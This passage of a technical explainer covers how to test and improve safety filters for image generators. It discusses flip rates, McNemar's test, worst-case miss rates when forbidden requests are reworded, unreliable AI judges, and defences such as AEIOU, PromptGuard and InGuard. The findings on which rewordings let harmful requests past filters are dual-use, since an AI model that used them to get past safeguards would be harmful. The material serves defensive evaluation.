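People then need to check that each pair does what its writer intended. One good way is to give the two versions to separate readers, who describe the scene and apply the policy without knowing the filter's decision. If readers disagree about who is chasing whom, the pair isn't evidence that the filter is wrong.

This check can remove a large share of the test cases. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44% of the test cases from leading automatic methods were false alarms, because the edit had changed the meaning or broken the grammar.

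An existing dataset's labels also need checking. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often language-model judges change their verdict on a chat answer when only the text around it changes. Human reviewers checked 100 changed verdicts and confirmed that 90 were the judge's errors. In the other 10, the dataset had labelled an answer as a refusal although it contained harmful content.

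Some requests remain ambiguous under any policy, and a test should report them separately. Weng and colleagues classed cases as clear or ambiguous by whether human labels agreed. Under equivalent versions of the policy, 18% to 43% of the changed verdicts were on clear cases, so ambiguity in the requests does not explain those changes.

Two tests of the same filter could produce very different flip rates because one contains more borderline prompts. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), paraphrasing changed six moderation models' decisions on fewer than 1% of the texts they had scored as clearly safe, but on 24% to 83% of those with middling scores.

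### Testing the stages separately and together

Testers can run a prompt filter on all the pairs without generating any pictures. The image filter needs its own test on a fixed set of pictures, including cats chasing mice and mice chasing cats. If the set contains only pictures whose prompts passed the prompt filter, testers learn little about how the image filter handles the requests that the prompt filter blocks. When a language model rewrites prompts, testers should save the rewritten text so they can tell whether the rewriter or the generator changed the roles.

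*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested systems that edit an existing picture on request, so it could vary the text and the picture separately.

| Request and picture | Refused by Gemini | Refused by GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe request | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Neutral request, unsafe picture | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Harmless request, safe picture | 14.0% | 11.5% |

A neutral request might be to improve the quality of a violent picture. Both systems refused most unsafe requests, but their responses to neutral requests suggest that they relied far more on the text than on the picture, which a single refusal rate would not have shown. The study also tested two versions of Qwen, which almost never refused explicitly.

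The complete system needs a test as well, because separate results for each stage don't determine how the stages perform together. Suppose the prompt filter misses 20% of forbidden requests and the image filter misses 30% of forbidden pictures. If the misses were independent, 6% of the requests would get past both filters. If the image filter missed every picture that the prompt filter let through, 20% would.

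### Generating several images

If an image filter blocks each picture from a prompt with probability $q$, two independent runs of that prompt get different decisions with probability

$$2q(1-q)$$

For $q = 0.1$, this is 18%, so a test with one picture per version could find that flip rate even if wording had no effect. A better test generates, say, ten pictures per version, using the same ten sets of starting noise for both versions, and compares the shares that the filter blocks.

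Test results also depend on the scoring rule. Suppose each picture generated from a prompt has an independent 10% chance of being forbidden. The expected share of forbidden pictures is 10% however many the testers generate, but the chance of at least one rises from 19% with two pictures to 65% with ten. Tests that count a prompt as a failure if any picture is forbidden are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of pictures per prompt.

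Averages over many pictures are much steadier. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained the same generator five times and measured each version's rate of unsafe pictures with five generation seeds, which set the starting noise. The 25 rates averaged about 22%, with a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points. Random variation in generation accounted for half of the variance, and differences between training runs for 6%.

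A language-model filter may need repeated runs too. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four chat models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Between 18% and 28% of the requests led to different outcomes across the 20 runs, such as a refusal in one and a full answer in another.

For one model, a single run agreed with the overall result 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest temperature. Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at a low temperature and more at higher temperatures. The tests used chat models answering requests, so a filter may need a different number of runs.

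Rerunning identical prompts also gives a baseline for the effect of rewording. Weng and colleagues call the difference the excess flip rate:

$$\text{excess flip rate} = \text{flip rate after rewording} - \text{flip rate on rerun}$$

If rewording changes 8% of decisions and rerunning changes 3%, the excess over rerunning is 5 percentage points. One judge in *Style Over Substance* changed its verdict on 4.8% of texts when rerun, a higher rate than after any of the edits, so the study drew no conclusion about that judge's sensitivity to wording.

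### Flip rate and net change

Suppose testers have $n$ pairs that describe the same scene in two orders. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that the filter blocks only in the first order, and $c$ the number that it blocks only in the second. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad \text{net change in block rate} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

In this invented example with 400 pairs, half of the scenes are forbidden.

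| Scene | Blocked in both orders | Blocked only in the first | Blocked only in the second | Allowed in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 150 | 18 | 2 | 30 |
| Permitted | 10 | 6 | 6 | 178 |
| Total | 160 | 24 | 8 | 208 |

Here $b = 24$ and $c = 8$. The flip rate is 32 out of 400, or 8%. The filter blocks 46% of prompts in the first order and 42% in the second, a net change of 4 percentage points.

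McNemar's test shows whether the flips favour one direction more than chance would explain. It ignores the pairs with matching decisions and uses only the flips:

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(24-8)^2}{24+8} = 8.0$$

If neither order made blocking more likely, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. A value above about 3.84 would then occur roughly 5% of the time. With 32 flips, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would occur about 0.7% of the time, so the example is good evidence that the filter blocks more often in the first order.

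A low McNemar statistic doesn't show that a filter is consistent, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the net change, as in the dialect study. With 16 flips each way, the net change and McNemar's statistic would both be zero, but the flip rate would still be 8%.

The overall net change also combines two kinds of error, missed forbidden requests and blocked permitted ones. In the example, the filter misses 32 of the 200 forbidden requests in the first order (16%) and 48 in the second (24%). It blocks 16 of the 200 permitted requests in either order (8%). The second order therefore leads to more missed requests without reducing over-blocking, which can't be seen from the net change of 4 points alone.

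The flip rate does not count errors that the filter makes in both orders. The filter allows 30 forbidden requests in both orders and blocks 10 permitted ones in both. These 40 errors outnumber the 32 flips, and testers can find them only if they know the correct decision for each request.

When only one scene in a pair is forbidden, as with the two chases, the filter must block the cat chasing the mouse and allow the mouse chasing the cat. The flip rate alone doesn't show whether it does, because a filter that got every prompt in these pairs wrong would also have a flip rate of 100%.

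The number of pairs matters because McNemar's test depends on the number of flips. With 100 pairs, 6 flips in one direction and 2 in the other would give the same flip rate and net change as before, but the statistic would be only 2.0. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 400 pairs came from 20 sentence templates, they would provide less evidence than 400 separate requests. Weng and colleagues allow for this by grouping results from the same case when calculating the margin of error.

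### The worst case over several versions

Many tests use one wording of each request. If that wording gets through 2% of the time, the filter seems to miss 2% of forbidden requests. But suppose each request has ten versions, and each version independently has a 2% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

About 18% of the requests would then get through in some version, nine times the rate for a single wording.

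For $N$ forbidden requests, let $m_{ij}$ be 1 if the filter allows version $j$ of request $i$, and 0 if it blocks it. The worst-case miss rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j m_{ij}$$

The maximum is 1 if any version gets through. The same formula gives worst-case over-blocking if $m_{ij}$ instead marks permitted requests that the filter blocks. In the example with 400 pairs, the worst-case miss rate is 25%, compared with 16% and 24% for the two orders measured separately. Worst-case over-blocking is 11%, compared with 8% for each order.

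A filter's results on different versions of a request are correlated, because the versions share a meaning and usually many words. If 2% of requests get through in each of ten versions, the share that get through in at least one version could be anywhere from 2%, if the same requests get through every time, to 20%, if different requests get through each time, so it has to be measured by testing.

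In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent five chat models 370 harmful requests, each in its original wording and in four other forms. A separate model judged the answers. Depending on the chat model, between 12% and 28% of the requests led to a harmful answer in at least one form. If failures had been independent across forms, the range would have been 26% to 58%. Three of the new forms relied on the same machine translation system, which may have made their failures more alike.

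No single form was the most dangerous for every model. On average, testing one form found about 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, and testing three found about 85%. Between 5% and 13% of the requests were safe in the original wording but failed in another form. In a similar experiment with harmless requests, 6% to 18% were answered in the original wording but refused in another form.

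Extra attempts alone could also produce a higher worst case, since a filter that randomly misses 2% of prompts on each run would miss about 18% of them at least once in ten runs of identical text. Zhou, Yao and colleagues checked for this by sending the original wording five times to two of the models at temperature zero, and no request that had been safe became unsafe. A test of ten orderings needs a similar comparison with ten runs of one ordering. The results should also include the number of versions tested, because adding a version can only raise the worst case or leave it unchanged.

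### What T2I-RiskyPrompt can and can't test

*T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a recent safety benchmark, is a useful example because it has detailed labels and covers many kinds of harm. Its 6,432 prompts fall into six categories and 14 subcategories.

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Pornography | Explicit, borderline |
| Violence | Weapons and conflicts, bloody content |
| Disturbing content | Terrifying, other |
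| Illegal activities | Drug crimes, illegal trade, theft and robbery, other |
| Copyright | Logos, cartoon characters |
| Political sensitivity | Political figures, political metaphors |

GPT-4o assigned the categories and people checked them. About a sixth of the prompts have more than one label. Each prompt also has a risk reason, which names the harmful elements that people found in its pictures. The benchmark excludes prompts whose test pictures did not show the intended harm.

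The prompt set doesn't test changes in wording or order, and the way it was built makes such variation unlikely. Language models first rewrote all the prompts in a similar style. The researchers then removed any prompt whose CLIP similarity to another exceeded 0.8. CLIP usually scores a sentence and its reordered copy well above 0.8, so this step would remove most reordered copies, including those that describe a different scene.

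The benchmark also contains no permitted requests, so it can't measure over-blocking. Its main measure is the share of prompts for which at least one of two pictures is harmful. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with different filters:

| Filter | Prompts with a harmful picture |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Keyword list | 11.9% |
| NSFW-T, for prompts | 17.0% |
| NSFW-I, for images | 66.2% |
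| Q16, for images | 51.0% |
| All four | 8.9% |

A filter that blocked every prompt would score 0%, the best possible result. The keyword list has another advantage, because its creators took the keywords from the benchmark's own prompts. For logos and cartoon characters, they included every name in the benchmark, so the list detects 100% of those prompts. This result doesn't show how the list would handle new requests.

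*T2I-RiskyPrompt* could still supply the forbidden prompts for a test of word order. Testers would need to add reworded versions that keep the meaning, similar prompts that are permitted, and human checks. The dataset's risk reasons would remain valid for versions that describe the same scene. Versions that change the meaning would need new labels, because swapping two roles can remove the harm.

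### Checking the judge

Large tests usually use a vision-language model to judge whether a generated image is forbidden. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* gives this judge the image and the risk reason, and asks for a yes-or-no answer. This suits a test of word order because the judge can receive the same instructions for both wordings of a prompt. If it received the user's prompt instead, rewording could influence the judge as well as the generator.

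The judge's reported accuracy averages 91.8%, compared with 71.0% when the same model received only a general definition of each category. These averages probably measure only the share of harmful pictures detected. Another detector in the comparison scored 0.1% on political figures, which would be almost impossible if many of the pictures were safe, because a detector that flags almost nothing classifies safe pictures correctly. The judge's false-alarm rate is therefore unknown.

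That missing figure can change the result considerably. Let $r$ be the share of pictures that the judge flags, $d$ its detection rate and $a$ its false-alarm rate. The estimated share of forbidden pictures is

$$\frac{r-a}{d-a}$$

If the judge flags 10% of pictures and detects 91.8% of forbidden ones, the estimated share of forbidden pictures is 10.9% with no false alarms and 5.8% if the judge wrongly flags 5% of permitted pictures. Testers therefore need human labels for a sample of both forbidden and permitted pictures. A check like the one for OTS-Bench's judge helps only if the sample resembles the main test.

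Judges can also do worse on unfamiliar material. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on chat answers with 6,442 human-verified labels. On deliberately hostile inputs, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), even harmless changes of style had an effect. Retelling the answers as stories made some judges miss more harmful content, while turning them into bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

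A judge may also fail to follow the policy it receives. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they mostly kept applying their own standard of safety when given a different one. Judges responded more strongly in tests by Weng and colleagues, where replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. Weng and colleagues nevertheless say the judges reacted about as strongly to rewording as to real policy changes, which is hard to reconcile with the excess flip rate of at most 9.1 points they report for rewording.

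As a simple check, testers can reverse the stand-in policy so that it forbids a mouse chasing a cat and permits a cat chasing a mouse, then run the same pictures again. A judge that follows the policy will reverse its verdicts on clear pictures of both chases.

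## What makes filters depend less on wording?

Training a moderation model on several wordings of the same text can make its decisions more consistent. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) introduced a way to do this and tested it on six open models that moderate chat assistants' answers. The method could also work for image-prompt filters, but the gains may differ in size because it was not tested on image prompts.

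Two refusals can get very different safety scores. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, where 1 is the safest. "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", which contains the word "unsafe", scored only 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5.

### Training for consistent scores

A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, produced the sets of paraphrases by rewording each answer several times, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone. The same model then discarded versions that it classified as different in meaning. On 1,379 sentence pairs with human ratings, 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. Counting only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but it then found fewer than 7% of the close pairs. Some sets may therefore contain paraphrases that changed the meaning.

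The study counts a text as flipped if at least one paraphrase changes the decision on it. Before training, between 36% and 75% of texts with clearly unsafe scores flipped. These percentages are rough because they are consistent with small counts, such as 5 of 14 and 17 of 32.

The training pulls all the scores in a set towards one target. For $n$ paraphrases with scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and the target $\hat{p}$, it minimises

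$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|$$

The average score can be a poor target. Suppose five versions of a harmful answer score 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.90. Using their average, 0.43, as the target would push the three correct scores up towards the threshold. The study instead picks a percentile based on whether the scores are lopsided. If a few lie far above the rest, as here, it uses the 25th percentile, which is 0.22. If a few lie far below, it uses the 75th, and if the scores are roughly symmetrical, the 40th.

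| Moderation model | Flip rate, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| LLaMA Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

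Each flip rate is an average that gives equal weight to the clearly unsafe, middling and clearly safe groups of texts, so a handful of unsafe texts count as much as more than a thousand safe ones. The accuracy figures come from a separate benchmark with human labels.

The method needs no human labels because the target comes from the model's own scores. But a model that misclassifies most versions of a text will learn to misclassify all of them. The smaller ShieldGemma became the most consistent of the six, yet it was still wrong on about half of the benchmark.

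The gains only partly extended to styles missing from the training data, such as legal language and pirate talk. Flips on clearly unsafe texts fell for all six models, but flips on clearly safe texts rose for three of them, which could mean more over-blocking. For the larger Granite Guardian, flips on clearly safe texts rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

*Guarding the Meaning* also reports a benefit from temperature scaling, a standard way of making a model's confidence match its accuracy. For ShieldGemma, the flip rate among texts with middling scores fell from 50% to 3%. But temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it can't change any decisions. The rate fell because texts moved between score groups, and the total number of flips stayed the same.

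### Consistency can hide a loss of sensitivity

Training for consistency alone would reward a filter that gives every text the same score, so training must also make the filter score different meanings differently. The study's models came close to this failure when the target was the average. For the larger models, flips among texts with middling scores fell to 13.8%, compared with 28.7% for the percentile method, but accuracy dropped by 0.7 points because the models had shifted towards labelling everything safe.

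A bad paraphrase causes a similar problem. For example, the study pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", but the first keeps everyone out and the second keeps out only people without permission. The larger LLaMA Guard originally scored them 0.21 and 0.90. After training, it scored them 0.12 and 0.44, so both counted as unsafe and the difference in meaning no longer affected the decision.

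The risk is greater for word order, because a careless paraphrase of "a cat chasing a mouse" can swap the animals without changing any words. The stand-in policy forbids only the cat chasing the mouse, so a filter trained to ignore all reordering would always misjudge one of the two prompts.

Training could penalise this directly. Let $F$ be a set of wordings of the forbidden scene and $G$ a set of wordings of the permitted one, and let a higher score $s$ mean that a prompt is more likely to be forbidden. With $m$ as the required gap, the extra penalty could be

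$$\max\Bigl(0,\; m - \bigl(\min_{x \in F} s(x) - \max_{y \in G} s(y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The penalty is zero only when every forbidden wording scores at least $m$ above every permitted one. If $m$ is 0.40, a filter that ignores order always has a penalty of 0.40. The invented transformer classifier from the earlier comparison scored the forbidden prompts 0.62 and 0.47 and the permitted one 0.58, so its penalty would be 0.51. This is an untested sketch of a method for prompt filters, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues improved CLIP by training it on captions with swapped words. People would also need to confirm which wordings belong in which set.

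### Using the generator's own text encoder

A separate prompt filter may interpret a prompt differently from the generator. In *AEIOU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoid part of this mismatch by taking the filter's signal from the generator's own text encoder.

An encoder such as CLIP has many layers, each with several attention heads, and its final embedding mixes all their outputs. Wang and colleagues found that some heads separate harmful prompts from harmless ones much better than the final embedding does. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, they used labelled prompts to find a direction $u^{l,h}$ along which the two groups lie far apart and vary little. With $c^{l,h}(p)$ for that head's contribution to the last token of prompt $p$, the score is

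$$\text{score}(p) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\langle c^{l,h}(p),\, u^{l,h}\rangle}{\|u^{l,h}\|}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ is the number of heads per layer. Each term measures how far the prompt lies in the harmful direction for one head, and the filter blocks the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

| Filter | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Time per prompt |
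|---|---|---|---|
| AEIOU with CLIP | 98.3% | 0.9% | 0.64 ms |
| AEIOU with T5 | 97.3% | 1.0% | 6.71 ms |
| GuardT2I | 71.0% | 7.8% | 352 ms |
| LatentGuard | 50.2% | 14.0% | 168 ms |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 47.6% | 1.2% | 923 ms |
| OpenAI Moderation | 29.8% | 0.1% | 1,288 ms |

AEIOU adds almost no delay, because the generator has to run its encoder anyway. The times for the two commercial services probably include network delays.

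The low rate of false alarms is less convincing because of how the harmless prompts were chosen. They were picture captions from which the researchers had removed every example with a sensitive word, while most of the harmful prompts came from users of image generators and from other online collections. AEIOU reached 95.8% accuracy with only ten training prompts, which suggests that the two groups were easy to tell apart, perhaps partly by style.

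Harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones are a much harder test. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) tested a text-only classifier on 1,600 such prompts from the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues and found that it wrongly flagged 38.4%. AEIOU's false-alarm rate could also be far higher on such prompts.

Some evidence suggests that AEIOU still detects harmful prompts when they are reworded. A version trained without any disguised prompts still caught at least 98% of them in each of five collections. It is more doubtful that AEIOU can detect a change of roles. When Wang and colleagues deleted the words that contributed most to the score, the number of harmful pictures fell from 87 to 5 out of 100. A signal that depends on a few words suits a policy against nudity or blood, but it may not distinguish the two chases, which contain the same words. An operator could compute new directions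 from labelled prompts for both chases, but this would work only if some heads respond to who is chasing whom.

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* moves the check into the image generator, where a simple classifier uses the network's internal values during the early steps. For violent prompts in the Z-Image generator, detection rose from 42.4% at layer 0 to 95.5% at layer 14. Combining three points in generation raised the average across several generators from 92.2% to 94.5%. A check at this stage might also detect roles better than a prompt filter, since Spingarn and colleagues found that recent image networks can themselves work out relations between words.

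### Inspecting the picture and rewriting the prompt

A check on the text alone can't show whether the generator will draw what the prompt describes. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* therefore uses a method that generates a picture first and gives it to a vision-language model along with the original prompt. The model either accepts the picture or writes a new prompt, which the generator uses to draw another. The process ends when the model accepts a picture or after a set number of rounds.

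The researchers trained the vision-language model on 3,390 prompts and their pictures, for which GPT-4.1 had decided whether to keep or rewrite the prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded rewrites that led to safer pictures without losing the original request. For the original prompt $p_0$ and a picture $I$, the reward is

$$R(p_0, I) = \bigl(1 - Q(I)\bigr) + \beta\, S\bigl(f(p_0), g(I)\bigr)$$

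Here $Q$ is the harm score from the image filter Q16, $S$ is the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the picture, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The model also receives a small bonus for accepting a picture, to discourage needless rewriting.

The table shows results for 300 prompts from a safety benchmark, with pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. POSI is an older system that rewrites prompts without using the picture. Another model, BLIP, scores the fit with the prompt, and higher scores are better.

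| System | Pictures flagged as inappropriate | Fit with the prompt | Prompts that ended with an accepted picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 49% | | |
| POSI | 24% | 0.2301 | |
| 3B model, one round | 18% | 0.2329 | 7.9% |
| 3B model, three rounds | 13% | 0.2122 | 14.8% |
| 7B model, one round | 19% | 0.2446 | 36.8% |
| 7B model, three rounds | 16% | 0.2385 | 89.0% |

More rounds made the pictures safer, but they matched the request less well. Part of the safety gain may be specific to Q16, because the study used this filter both for the reward and, with a nudity detector, for the final measurement.

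The smaller model rewrote far more prompts than necessary. About 51% of the original pictures passed both detectors, but the model accepted only 7.9% of all the originals. It therefore rewrote at least 43% of the prompts even though their pictures had passed both detectors. For the larger model, this minimum is about 14%. Some of these pictures may have contained harm that the detectors missed.

Without rewriting, each prompt needs one picture, and every rewrite adds another. With a limit of three rounds, the smaller model needed about 3.7 pictures per prompt and the larger one about 2.0, if the acceptance rates in the table and the study's two-round results are cumulative.

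This approach can catch an error that no prompt filter can detect. If a generator draws a cat chasing a mouse for "a mouse chasing a cat", the vision-language model could detect the reversal and describe the positions more explicitly. But the training barely rewards this correction, because CLIP barely distinguishes captions with reversed relations. A rewrite that reverses or removes the chase would lose almost none of the reward for matching the request.

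### Adding trained safety text

Another way to avoid a sudden switch between allowing and blocking is to steer every picture. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds four artificial words to the end of each prompt. These are trained embeddings with no written form, one each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content.

For training, they edited harmful pictures to remove only the harmful parts. They then adjusted the artificial words so that the generator's noise estimate moved towards the one for the edited picture and away from the original's. They also included harmless prompts and pictures in the training data to try to keep images from ordinary requests unchanged.

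Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, replaced the edited pictures with text. A language model rewrote harmful prompts into safe ones, which gave 572 pairs, and training moved the noise estimate for the harmful prompt towards the one for its safe version. They also added a gate, a classifier that estimates how harmful the prompt is on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma$ for that estimate and $v^*$ for the trained embedding, the system adds

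$$v' = \gamma v^*$$

A harmless prompt should have a $\gamma$ close to 0, which almost turns the defence off. Jing and colleagues compared both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured how well images matched harmless prompts using CLIP's similarity score, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Unsafe pictures | Fit with harmless prompts | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 26.56 | 0.58 s |
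| PromptGuard | 6.2% | 25.75 | 0.59 s |
| PromptSafe | 2.4% | 26.30 | 0.58 s |

Neither method noticeably slows the generator. The gate is important for quality, because removing it in a separate test lowered PromptSafe's fit score from 26.34 to 22.55. Stronger training also lowers the fit score. At one setting for sexual content, it reduced the share of unsafe pictures to 1.0%, but the fit score dropped to 20.34.

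PromptGuard adds the same text to every prompt, but its effect can still depend on the wording. In the dialect study by Kim and colleagues, it over-blocked at least about twice as many harmless requests in dialect as in standard English. Even the standard English rate of 20.2% is hard to reconcile with PromptGuard's own paper, in which Yuan and colleagues found that the average similarity between harmless prompts and their pictures fell by only 0.0056. The dialect study counted a request as over-blocked only if this similarity fell by more than 0.1, so a 20.2% rate should lower the average by at least 0.02 unless many other pictures improved. The studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

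PromptSafe's gate brings back some dependence on the prompt's wording, because it classifies CLIP's embedding of the text. It classified 99.1% of harmful prompts and 93.0% of harmless ones correctly. A small change in $\gamma$ changes the strength of the defence only slightly, so there is no threshold at which the result flips. But if a rewording moves $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.8, the user may get a very different picture.

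The two methods also put their trained text in different places, PromptGuard after the prompt and PromptSafe before it. Each token in CLIP's text encoder attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a suffix leaves the embeddings of the user's words unchanged, while a prefix that passes through the encoder can alter all of them. The comparison doesn't show whether placement matters, because the training and the gate differ as well.

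Steering is poorly suited to a policy that depends on who does what to whom. Training that moves pictures away from "a cat chasing a mouse" could also suppress the permitted "a mouse chasing a cat", or chases in general, unless the training data include both scenes and the training preserves the permitted one.

### The order of the defences matters too

In *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined two defences and found that their order made a large difference. One defence uses a text classifier to find the most harmful tokens in a prompt and changes their embeddings until the classifier's score falls. The other adds a trained suffix of 20 tokens. The researchers counted how often a detector found exposed body parts in images generated from a benchmark of 4,703 prompts.

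| Defence | Detections |
|---|---|
| None | 659 |
| Suffix only | 38 |
| Modification only | 43 |
| Modification, then suffix | 47 |
| Suffix, then modification | 201 |

Modifying the prompt first worked much better than adding the suffix first, but neither combination worked better than using a single defence. The differences between 38, 43 and 47 are small enough to be due to chance.

Xie and colleagues suggest that the suffix misled the classifier, so the modification step no longer worked properly. That alone can't explain the result, because the suffix with no modification at all should leave about 38 detections, not 201. Another possible explanation is that the generator drew from the prompt without the suffix, as it does in the final line of their published procedure. The suffix could then have made a harmful prompt look safe to the classifier but been missing when the generator made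 the picture. If that line is a misprint, the modification must have undone much of the suffix's effect.

A service should check the user's prompt before adding any defensive text, and then check the final text sent to the generator. Otherwise, the filter's result may reflect the added text rather than the user's request.

### Checking both the prompt and the picture

A prompt filter can save the computation needed to generate a forbidden picture. An image filter can catch a picture in which the generator has reversed the roles, provided that the filter can tell who is chasing whom. Wang and colleagues recommend combining AEIOU with image moderation.

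Using an image filter as well as a prompt filter can increase over-blocking. If the prompt filter wrongly blocks 4% of permitted requests and the image filter would wrongly block 3%, together they block between 4% and 7%, depending on how much their errors overlap. Adding another stage that can only block requests will never lower this rate.

An operator can reduce the effect of wording by using the prompt score to decide how closely to inspect the picture. For example, the service could block prompts that score above 0.90, send pictures from prompts between 0.20 and 0.90 to a slower, more accurate judge, and give the rest an ordinary image check. The transformer classifier's three invented scores would then all send the picture to this judge. If 5% of prompts fell into the middle range and the judge took two seconds, the average delay would rise by only 0.1 seconds. Large changes in the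 score would still change how the service handled the request, and the judge would have to identify the roles correctly.

*InGuard* (2026) builds several checks into the generator. A small classifier grades the prompt from the text encoder's embeddings, and a second component alters the embeddings of risky prompts. A detector also checks an estimate of what the finished picture will contain partway through denoising. Because the early steps mostly determine the layout, this check could in principle detect which animal is in front before the generator has drawn the details.

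Across five open generators, *InGuard* reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8%, about the same as or better than a guardrail outside the generator. It disturbed harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than that guardrail did, so if the guardrail affected 10% of harmless requests, InGuard would affect roughly 3% to 4%. The second component still depends on the accuracy of the prompt classifier and on a fixed list of concepts, and the study lists scenes with several copyrighted characters as a remaining weakness.
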